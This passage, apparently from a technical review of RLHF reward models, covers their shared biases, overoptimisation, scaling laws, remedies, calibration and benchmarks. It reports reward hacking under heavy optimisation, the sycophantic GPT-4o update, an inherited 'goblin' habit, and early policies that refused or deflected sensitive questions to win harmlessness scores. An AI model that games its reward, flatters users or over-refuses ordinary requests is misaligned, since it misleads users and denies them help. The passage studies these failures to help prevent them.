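where $r^*$ is the true score, $b$ is a bias that all the networks share, and $e_i$ is network $i$'s own error. If these individual errors are independent, averaging $n$ networks shrinks them in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so five networks leave about 45% of the typical error and 100 leave 10%. The shared bias does not shrink at all. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as the number of networks grows, a policy trained on their average does as well as one trained on $r^*+b$, which may be much worse than one trained on $r^*$.

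Averaging reward models takes less compute than it did in 2023. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three output layers on one network and gets about the same gold reward as three separate networks. But the three outputs share almost all their weights, so they probably share most of the errors from pretraining. Christian and colleagues' results suggest that averaging reward models from different families, such as Llama and Gemma, would cancel some of their inherited values, but the researchers did not test this.

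### Length, formatting and flattery

Networks often share a bias because they have learned the same shortcut, a feature that predicts people's choices in the data but isn't what people cared about. For example, an AI judge relies on a shortcut when it picks a sympathetic response because the response uses bullet points.

A network that favours lists may have learned a shortcut, or it may have learned correctly that people like lists. To tell these apart, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to strengthen one feature of each response while changing the rest as little as possible. They tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models trained on Skywork.

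On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of the pairs. People slightly disliked the added features overall (an average correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while the reward models favoured them (+0.36). The size of the problem varied by feature:

- **Jargon and vagueness:** The reward models chose these responses far more often than people did, and disagreed with people on more than half the pairs. This is clear exaggeration.
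- **Lists:** The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists about as much, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. This looks like a real human preference.
- **Flattery:** The reward models chose flattering responses about as often as people did, but still disagreed with them on about 40% of the pairs. They had roughly the right overall rate but were poor at predicting when people would like flattery.

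When used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Newer models have replaced all three. Excessive flattery has also appeared in publicly released models, most visibly in a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

Small imbalances in the training data may explain part of the exaggeration. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one response used a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. A network that learned the jargon figure exactly would add about 0.18 points to the score of a response with jargon. If two responses were otherwise equal, even this small difference would make best-of-N sampling pick the one with jargon every time, although the data showed only a slight preference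 for it.

To correct the biases, the researchers took comparisons in which neither response had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs and some ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. The average score on RewardBench barely changed.

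The correction increased disagreement for features the networks hadn't overvalued, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. This happened because the new pairs always put the feature in the losing response, even though people sometimes like it. Developers therefore need human judgements to decide which biases to correct. The improvements may also be somewhat overstated, since GPT-4o wrote the altered responses for both training and testing, and the networks may partly have learned to recognise its rewriting.

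### Opening words

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) found a shortcut that short statements such as "I am a woman." can trigger when placed in front of a response. They trained networks that read two responses together, including one built on Llama 2 that learned from votes on a Reddit forum for legal advice. When this network compared a response with a copy that had "I am a woman." added at the start, it chose the copy 98.8% of the time.

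The statement could outweigh the quality of the advice. The network's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points from its normal 79% when "I am a woman." came before the worse response and nothing came before the better one. Similarly, "I am black." lowered accuracy by up to 15 points. On a forum about human resources, accuracy fell to 47%, below chance, when the better response began "I am a man." and the worse one began "I am a woman."

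Part of this effect is unrelated to gender. On the legal forum, adding "I am a man." also beat adding no statement 93% of the time, so the network may have learned to favour any personal opening. But "I am a woman." beat "I am a man." in 90% of cases, so gender matters too. We don't know whether the forum's voters share this bias, because nobody asked them to judge responses with these openings. Kumar and colleagues use these artificial statements to probe the network, not to imitate real responses.

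The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Networks trained on Anthropic's comparisons, where AI models wrote the responses, generally favoured responses with no statement, perhaps because a claim to be a man or a woman looks odd in an AI's answer. The language models also had different biases before preference training. For example, Flan-T5 strongly favoured "white" over "hispanic", and Falcon-7B did the opposite. Their biases became much more alike after training on the Reddit data.

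This seems to conflict with Christian and colleagues' finding that differences between starting models persist. One possible explanation is that forum comments contain many personal statements, so every network may have learned similar preferences about them from the Reddit data. Few comparisons in any dataset bear on whether love is greater than freedom, so the starting model can have more influence there.

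To reduce the bias, Kumar and colleagues made three versions of each training comparison with randomly chosen opening statements and kept the original label. Each statement then appeared before both winning and losing responses, so it no longer predicted the winner. After this training, the openings affected accuracy much less, and accuracy on ordinary comparisons changed little. The main drawback was the extra training data. Training with statements about race also reduced the effect of statements about gender, though less than training with the gender statements did.

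## What happens when a language model is trained against the preference model

A preference model can rank most pairs of responses correctly and still be a poor training signal for a policy. Its accuracy is an average over the kinds of responses that people compared. Training shifts the policy towards the highest-scoring responses, which are disproportionately ones the preference model overrates. It also leads the policy to produce responses unlike any in the comparisons, where the scores are least reliable.

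### Why the highest scores mislead

Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the preference model's score is the true quality plus an independent random error with the same distribution. This preference model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, which is respectable compared with real preference models.

If we sample 16 responses and keep the one with the highest score, its score averages 2.50, but its true quality averages only 1.25. The other 1.25 is error. Errors average zero over all responses, but picking the highest score favors responses whose errors raised their scores.

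This kind of error makes the score too high, but more searching still improves the result. Quality falls only if some errors are larger and of a different kind. Suppose one response in 1,000 uses a trick absent from the comparisons, and the network gives such responses a score of 8 when their true quality is −2. The table shows the averages for the selected response.

| Responses sampled | Score, random error only | True quality, random error only | Score, with the trick | True quality, with the trick |
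|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.58 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.97 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 6.74 | −0.42 |

With 1,000 samples, the selected response is worse than one picked at random, although its score is the highest in the table. The trick appears in about 0.2% of random pairs, so it lowers the preference model's accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, and an ordinary accuracy test would probably not detect the trick. Reinforcement learning can do more damage than best-of-N sampling because it can make the policy always write a response that it almost never wrote before.

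Researchers call it overoptimisation when the preference model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. This differs from overfitting, which shows up as errors on held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data. A preference model that has not overfitted can still reward bad outputs once the language model's outputs no longer resemble those in the training data.

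Bai and colleagues tested whether policies exploit errors in the preference model by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate preference model on each half. They trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones. The test probably understates the problem, since two networks trained on similar data can have the same errors.

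At an earlier stage of the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated answer to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Refusing or deflecting was an easy way to get a high harmlessness score. The comparisons did little to correct this, because workers had picked the more harmful of two replies and so never showed the network what an excellent reply to a difficult request looked like.

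### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Measuring overoptimisation with people is expensive, because they have to judge new responses at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score served as the gold reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs. Finally, they optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked the scores from both that model and the gold model.

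The small model's score kept climbing, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, these formulas fit the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon errors overtake the improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2. Under best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, and falls back to zero when $d$ is 5.

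The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling is $\log N-(N-1)/N$, so the peak in this example comes at about 1,400 samples per prompt, and returning to zero would take around 200 billion. In practice, the compute needed for sampling limits how far best-of-N can move a policy. Reinforcement learning does not have this limit and can move a policy much further.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so policies could be optimised further against them before the gold reward fell. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started better. Its gold reward peaked at almost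 the same KL divergence.

They explain the curve with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Random error in the score wastes some of the optimisation, as in the first half of the table above. They call this regressional Goodhart and associate it with a lower $\alpha$. Regressional Goodhart can't make the gold reward fall if the errors are independent and normally distributed. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy reaches responses where the patterns in the training data no longer hold. For example, longer answers might always be better in the comparisons but not at lengths that nobody compared.

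The same pattern appears with human judges. In OpenAI's earlier summarisation project, people liked the summaries more after light optimisation against the reward model and less after heavy optimisation. The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, when GPT-4 judges quality.

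In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the results can't show what happens when people choose a response that only appears to be what they want.

### How much improvement the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ (the furthest the policy may move from the reference policy), the attainable gain grows roughly as

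$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

With few comparisons, moving the policy further brings no benefit beyond a certain point. With a small KL budget, more comparisons bring none.

The theory behind the formula simplifies the problem a great deal. Every possible response has a true quality, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability $p$. The reference policy picks a suitable response without regard to quality, while the trained policy may use the comparisons in any way it can. Aouad and colleagues prove that its average gain in quality, $\Delta$, satisfies

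$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof has two halves. One concerns the KL budget and uses a standard inequality: the average of any quantity $f$ under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the old one. Let $f$ be $t$ times a response's quality above the average, for some positive number $t$. Under the reference policy, quality is normally distributed, so the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. This gives

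$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right side is smallest when $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This half doesn't depend on the data, so the limit applies even to a perfect preference model.

The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. Given these comparisons, any other response has average expected quality, so choosing it brings no expected gain. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best suitable response that people compared, and on average at most about $2pM$ of the compared responses are suitable. The highest of $m$ draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ on average, which gives the limit. (The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an average response.) With 10,000 comparisons and $p$ at 0.01, the limit is about 3.3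 standard deviations, and a KL budget above 5.3 can't raise it.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit if the comparisons cover every pair within a small set of responses, which reveals the set's full order. For example, 10,000 comparisons are enough to rank 141 responses. When both budgets are large, the resulting gain is within a factor of about 1.4 of the limit. This holds even with noisy labels, because each response's share of wins still gives nearly the right order once the set is large enough.

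They conclude from this that developers should let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The theory explains why the gain levels off, but not why it later falls. In their construction, a response's score is the best possible estimate of its quality given the data, and a policy that maximises that estimate doesn't do worse by moving further from the reference policy. The fall must therefore come from networks whose scores are worse estimates than the ones in the theory.

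#### The experiment

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its choices. A small language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt. The training sets ranged from 600 comparisons, covering two prompts, to all 300,000.

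The researchers then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each reward model, they tried best-of-N with $N$ up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold reward at any $N$. They also tried exponential tilting, which gives more weight to high-scoring responses in the pool and approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

For the smallest reward model with exact labels, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward across ten training sets. Curves based on $\sqrt M$ and $M$ explained 80.3% and 57.1%, so the gains clearly slow as data accumulate. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which wasn't significantly different from the result for $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the two larger reward models, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained between 97.0% and 98.9% of the variation and did significantly better than every alternative.

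The team then made the labels noisy by drawing each one from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them. For the smallest model under best-of-N, $\log M$ now fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$, at 95.4% against 95.1%. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ again fit better, at 96.3% against 95.7%. The two curves are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

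The square-root and logarithmic formulas differ more in what they imply for larger datasets. Going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons multiplies $\log M$ by 1.5. Under the square-root formula, this raises the data-limited bound by about 22%, whereas the bound would rise by 50% if it were proportional to $\log M$. Doubling the bound from its value at 10,000 comparisons would take 10 quadrillion comparisons under the square-root formula. These proportions are only a guide, because the fitted curves include constants that the simple formula omits.

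The experiment used no human judges. It didn't train a policy either, since best-of-N and tilting only select from responses the reference policy has already written. The larger datasets also covered more prompts, so we can't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied prompts.

The experiment also differs from the theory, in which comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset. Every test response was outside the dataset, so the networks could score it only by recognising features it shared with the training responses. Reading "response" in the theory as "type of response" would resolve this mismatch only if types behave like independent draws, which nobody has shown. The results are therefore better evidence for the shape of the curve than for this explanation of it.

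### Two failures that reached users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

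The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In some cases, the model's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

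OpenAI released the update because its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

Unlike the reward model in Gao and colleagues' experiment, which wrongly predicted the gold reward, the new reward may have predicted users' immediate reactions quite well, as the trial with real users suggests. But an immediate reaction isn't the same as a considered judgement of what is good for the user, so a more accurate model of thumbs-up clicks would not have solved the problem. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolates each change, so we don't know how much of the flattery came from the feedback reward.

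A later case is closer to an exploited error. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which users began to notice after GPT-5.1 was released. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality with a reward for playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

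The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but the model's mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion when that personality wasn't in use. OpenAI had also reused some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which reinforced the habit in later models. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. Adding a penalty or improving the reward in one round of training can't remove an error that is already in the next model's data.

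### Limiting how far the policy moves

The simplest remedy is to stop before the score becomes misleading, with a KL penalty, a fixed KL budget or a shorter training run. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping early. At a given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, while the small model's score was higher with it. The penalty could therefore keep the policy from passing the peak in gold reward, but it didn't raise that peak. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

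The developer also has to know where the peak is, but outside an experiment there is no gold reward to locate it with. Aouad and colleagues' rule specifies how the budget should grow with the data, but not where it should start, because that depends on quantities such as $p$ that nobody can measure directly.

KL divergence is also a crude measure of risk. In the example with the trick, a policy could use the trick in half of its responses at a KL divergence of 2.8. Best-of-100 sampling has a higher KL divergence but selects a response with the trick only about 10% of the time. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour a lot, and that a large change can leave both scores unchanged. They also found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide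 to a safe limit for the other.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

A KL limit leaves the preference model's errors in place. New human comparisons of the current policy's responses can correct them, because people can reject responses that exploit those errors. This was the purpose of Anthropic's weekly rounds. Bai and colleagues thought that preference models were unreliable at high scores because the data contained few responses that good.

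The weekly rounds also added data, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison. One policy learned from about 44,000 comparisons of early models' responses. The other learned from the same number, divided equally among early responses, those selected by best-of-N, and those from the updated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is some of the best evidence for the remedy, because the experiment used human judges and kept the amount of data constant.

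As the policy improves, new comparisons become harder for the preference model to predict. The final preference model was 74% accurate on pairs of responses from the early models, 70% on pairs selected by best-of-N and 67% on pairs from the updated policies. Reinforcement learning also narrows the range of a policy's responses, so there are fewer differences to compare. To counter this, Bai and colleagues had workers judge responses from several versions of the policy at once.

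Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of the benefit. If developers split the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model for each, the predicted gold reward rises by

$$\beta d\log k$$

Four rounds add $1.39\,\beta d$, and another four add only half that amount. The prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round. It also implies that new rounds don't recover what the policy loses to random error.

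Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold model in place of people. Overoptimisation generally decreased from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third, and every design still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives, though it also gave the later models more data.

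The policy's starting point also mattered. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was reliable but discarded the previous round's progress. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. The policy in these experiments had only 410 million parameters and the reward models had even fewer, so the number of useful rounds may differ for large models.

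By 2025, developers commonly collected comparisons in several rounds, but they did not treat this as a cure. Drawing on experience at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task well) and the loss of variety persisted despite repeated rounds. New comparisons also can't remove an error that the judges share. If users like flattery, they will favor flattering answers in the new comparisons too.

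### Scoring cautiously

Developers can also lower a response's score when the preference model's estimate is uncertain. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists this among the current lines of work, alongside retraining the preference model. Developers usually use a lower confidence bound or take the lowest score from several networks.

Neither helps when the preference model is confidently wrong or when the networks share a shortcut. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, for example, several networks gave higher scores to answers formatted as lists.

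The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that developers need to both limit how far training moves the policy and improve the reward. Optimising less doesn't fix an unreliable reward, and even an adjusted reward fails under enough optimisation. This fits the evidence that each remedy alone reduced overoptimisation but didn't end it.

### Checking answers automatically

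Developers don't need a preference model when a program can check the answer. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using such checks wherever possible, because they are hard to manipulate, and using a learned reward model for the remaining questions.

Shen and colleagues compared several kinds of reward within the same large training runs. On tasks with automatic checks, such as running code, test scores improved throughout. When a generative reward model compared each response with a known correct answer, scores improved until about step 2,800. When the reward came from a Bradley–Terry model, or from a generative model without a correct answer for comparison, scores improved until about step 2,100 and then declined. The rewards applied to different tasks, so part of the difference may come from the tasks.

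The researchers also examined responses to five million new prompts. For about 90% of the prompts, the scores implied that the policy's response was better than the reference response, which for most open-ended tasks was the best of several earlier attempts. When the researchers read these responses, they found that many were worse than the reference and that the highest-scoring ones showed the most severe reward hacking. Training on only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, and starting with mathematics and code, raised their larger model's score in human evaluations from 64.4 to 67.6.

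Automatic checks also have problems. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), rule-based rewards gave unstable results in mathematics and several other subjects, and performance eventually fell as training continued. Performance kept improving when a learned model marked each answer as right or wrong, possibly because fixed rules reject correct answers in an unexpected form, which matters more outside mathematics. Tests for code can also be incomplete, so a program may pass them without working properly.

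*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks, because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training and because retraining them took a lot of computation. For general requests it still needed a preference model, which it trained on 66,000 pairs judged by its own DeepSeek-V3. It kept only pairs with a clear winner, and it kept preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall so that the preference model would not learn to reward length. It used this reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking.

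## How the quality of the approximation is measured

The simplest test of a preference model is to hold back some comparisons during training, then count how often the network scores the chosen response higher on them. Guessing gets 50%. Even a perfect network would fall well short of 100%, because people disagree about which response is better and no prediction can match both choices.

### The ceiling on accuracy

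InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other roughly 73% of the time. When judges disagree this often, the most accurate network possible would predict the majority's choice on every pair. How often its predictions match a single judge's choices depends on how the disagreements are spread across the pairs.

If two judges agree on about 73% of pairs, the highest accuracy a model can reach in predicting a single judge's choices depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If every pair is equally contentious, each judge disagrees with the majority 16% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), so a model that always predicts the majority choice would match a single judge 84% of the time. If all judges agree on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, the same model would match a single judge on all of the first group and half of the second, or 73% overall. Any other pattern gives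 a maximum between these two figures.

Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups and trained preference models on data from four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by contractors in the group left out. The 72.4% could be close to the highest achievable accuracy or about 12 points below it, and we can't determine which from the accuracy alone.

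In OpenAI's earlier summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues found that contractors agreed with each other, and with the researchers, about 72% of the time, while the majority of three contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The majority's rate would have been about 78% if disagreement had been spread evenly across pairs, and still about 72% if it had all come from pairs on which people split 50-50. This suggests a ceiling near the upper end, although other agreement rates in the project have margins of error of about three points, and summaries may differ from InstructGPT's tasks.

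Datasets with several judgements per pair could show whether disagreement is spread evenly across pairs or concentrated in some of them. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges took opposite sides on 46% of the pairs in MultiPref, which has four judges per pair. That share is a poor test, because with 73% agreement between judges and no ties, it would be about 50% if disagreement were even and 47% if it were concentrated. The share of pairs with two judges on each side would be a better test, at 11% if disagreement were even and 20% if it were concentrated. Disagreement in MultiPref also varies by criterion, since 87% of examples received fully consistent labels for harmlessness.

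A network can agree with a careful judge more often than the people who labeled its training data do, because it averages over many people's quirks. On about 320 comparisons, the largest preference model that Bai and colleagues trained agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

### Calibration

Accuracy depends only on which response the network scores higher. Calibration measures whether the network's predicted probabilities match how often people prefer each response. If the network is well calibrated, people prefer a response it gives a 70% chance of winning about 70% of the time.

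To check, researchers sort pairs into bins by predicted probability and plot the share actually won in each bin. For a well-calibrated network, the points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error summarises the plot as the average distance from the diagonal:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,w_m-p_m\,\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of pairs in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of pairs, $w_m$ is the share of pairs in the bin that the network gets right, and $p_m$ is its average prediction for them. Suppose a network gets 76% right of the 600 pairs for which it predicts 70%, and 85% right of the 400 pairs for which it predicts 90%. It is under-confident in the first bin and overconfident in the second, and its error is 5.6 percentage points.

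The order of the responses affects the measured calibration. If the chosen response always came first, the first response would win 100% of the time in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026) therefore counts each pair in both orders, with opposite labels. A low calibration error isn't enough by itself, because a network that always outputs 50% is perfectly calibrated but can't predict which response people prefer.

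Bai and colleagues plotted accuracy against the difference in scores and compared it with the logistic curve that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve very closely. Those trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together were slightly under-confident. The researchers saw this as a reason to trust the scores as a reward, at least within the range they had tested, but found that calibration got worse at higher scores.

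Bai and colleagues' model was well calibrated on familiar pairs but could be overconfident on others. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it chose correctly 86% of the time, but in three of its mistakes it preferred, with extreme confidence, a polished, misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the misleading answer explained US presidential elections and gave the wrong number of electors. Anthropic's researchers had written that answer, whereas the model had trained only on text from language models.

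Recent calibration figures are hard to compare. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a calibration error on RewardBench of 26.7% for an untrained 32-billion-parameter judge and 5.2% for the best trained version, but this is the error in classifying responses as bad, normal or good, not in predicting which of two responses wins. *WildReward* (2026) reports 2.8% on pairs from another benchmark, RM-Bench, but only after rescaling the score differences using a fit to half the data, so this figure is weak evidence of how well calibrated the raw probabilities are.

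A weaker requirement is that a network be right more often when it is more confident. Wang and colleagues tested this with a network that outputs a range of possible scores for each response. When they discarded the 30% of decisions where the ranges overlapped most, accuracy on one set of helpfulness comparisons rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. On questions with checkable answers, the average gain was only 2.8 points.

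### The benchmarks and their labels

Held-out comparisons come from the same source as the training data, so developers also use shared benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks measure whether a network ranks correct responses above incorrect ones, rather than how well it predicts human preferences. A network that perfectly imitated human judges would therefore lose points whenever a wrong answer fooled them.

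The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) launched RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for preference models, in 2024. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. According to Ai2's announcement, a model gets an item right if it scores the chosen response higher. The items cover chat, harder chat questions, safety and reasoning. The *RewardBench* paper describes the reasons for many of the preferences as subtle but verifiable, such as a bug or a false statement.

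Developers soon reached scores above 90% on RewardBench, and the benchmark stopped being informative. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that gains above about 80% did not reliably carry over to newer tests. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

*RewardBench 2* is harder. For most of its roughly 1,900 prompts, the network must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. The labels come from a different procedure in each domain:

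- **Factuality:** Two language models judge each response separately, and the label stands only if they agree.
- **Precise instructions:** A program checks a requirement such as avoiding the letter u.
- **Mathematics:** The most common answer among many attempts counts as correct, and a person then checks every item.
- **Safety:** GPT-4o applies written criteria for when a model should refuse.
- **Focus:** A model answers a slightly altered prompt, which produces off-topic responses to the original one.
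- **Ties:** Several answers are equally right, as with "Name a color of the rainbow". The network should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should exceed the gaps among the right answers.

Surface features partly predict some of these labels. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search that identified length and formatting as predictors in the focus items, and headings in the factuality items. In the safety items, apologetic refusals were almost always preferred, because each item pairs one correct refusal with three responses that comply. A network that favoured every refusal would therefore score very well in this domain but would be a poor guide for a chatbot.

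RM-Bench tests for such shortcuts directly. Its wrong responses contain a small but decisive error, unsafe advice or a needless refusal, and each response, right or wrong, is written in three styles, from concise to long and heavily formatted. The correct response has the more elaborate style in easy comparisons, the same style as the wrong one in normal comparisons, and the plainer style in hard comparisons. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), an ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model scored 87.6% on easy comparisons, 70.6% on normal ones and 42.4% on hard ones, below the 50% expected from guessing.

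JudgeBench takes both responses in a pair from the same model to remove differences in writing habits. According to *FastGuide* (2026), each pair contains one objectively correct answer and one plausible but wrong one, and the pairs cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. One uses questions with verifiable answers. The other uses people's votes between responses, which makes PPE the main benchmark here for human preference.

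The table gives scores for two strong systems. Skywork-Reward-V2 is Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model, in the version also trained on the corrected labels. Skill-RM (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a general language model that can use criteria and checklists and run code before it outputs a judgment.

| Benchmark | What the labels record | Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) | Skill-RM, 27 billion parameters (June 2026) |
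|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mostly correctness | 97.8% | – |
| RewardBench 2 | Correctness | 86.5% | 85.0% |
| RM-Bench | Correctness | 96.0% | 91.5% |
| JudgeBench | Correctness | 83.4% | 82.1% |
| PPE Correctness | Correctness | 87.2% | – |
| PPE Preference | Human votes | 79.8% | – |

A larger version of Skill-RM reached 85.2% on JudgeBench, and OpenAI's o3-mini, a general reasoning model from early 2025, reached 86.2%. The frontier models of late 2026 would probably score higher. Progress has been fast. When RewardBench 2 appeared in June 2025, the highest score on it was 77.2%.

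The lowest figure in the Skywork column is for human votes, but there may be more room for improvement on other benchmarks. The maximum score on a correctness benchmark is near 100%, reduced only by wrong labels, while the maximum on votes depends on how often two voters would agree about the same pair.

### Whether a better score gives a better language model

*RewardBench 2* tested whether the benchmark scores of 113 reward models predict how well they perform in best-of-N sampling. Tulu 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, wrote 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, and each reward model picked one. The benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the picks. Most of the seven tests have checkable answers, so the result mainly shows that a benchmark of correctness predicts which reward models will pick correct answers.

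The results were different for reinforcement learning. The team trained Tulu 3 with PPO against each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version trained directly on the same comparisons, without a reward model, averaged 60.3. The weakest reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that did about as well as the directly trained one, so a higher benchmark score within that range made almost no difference.

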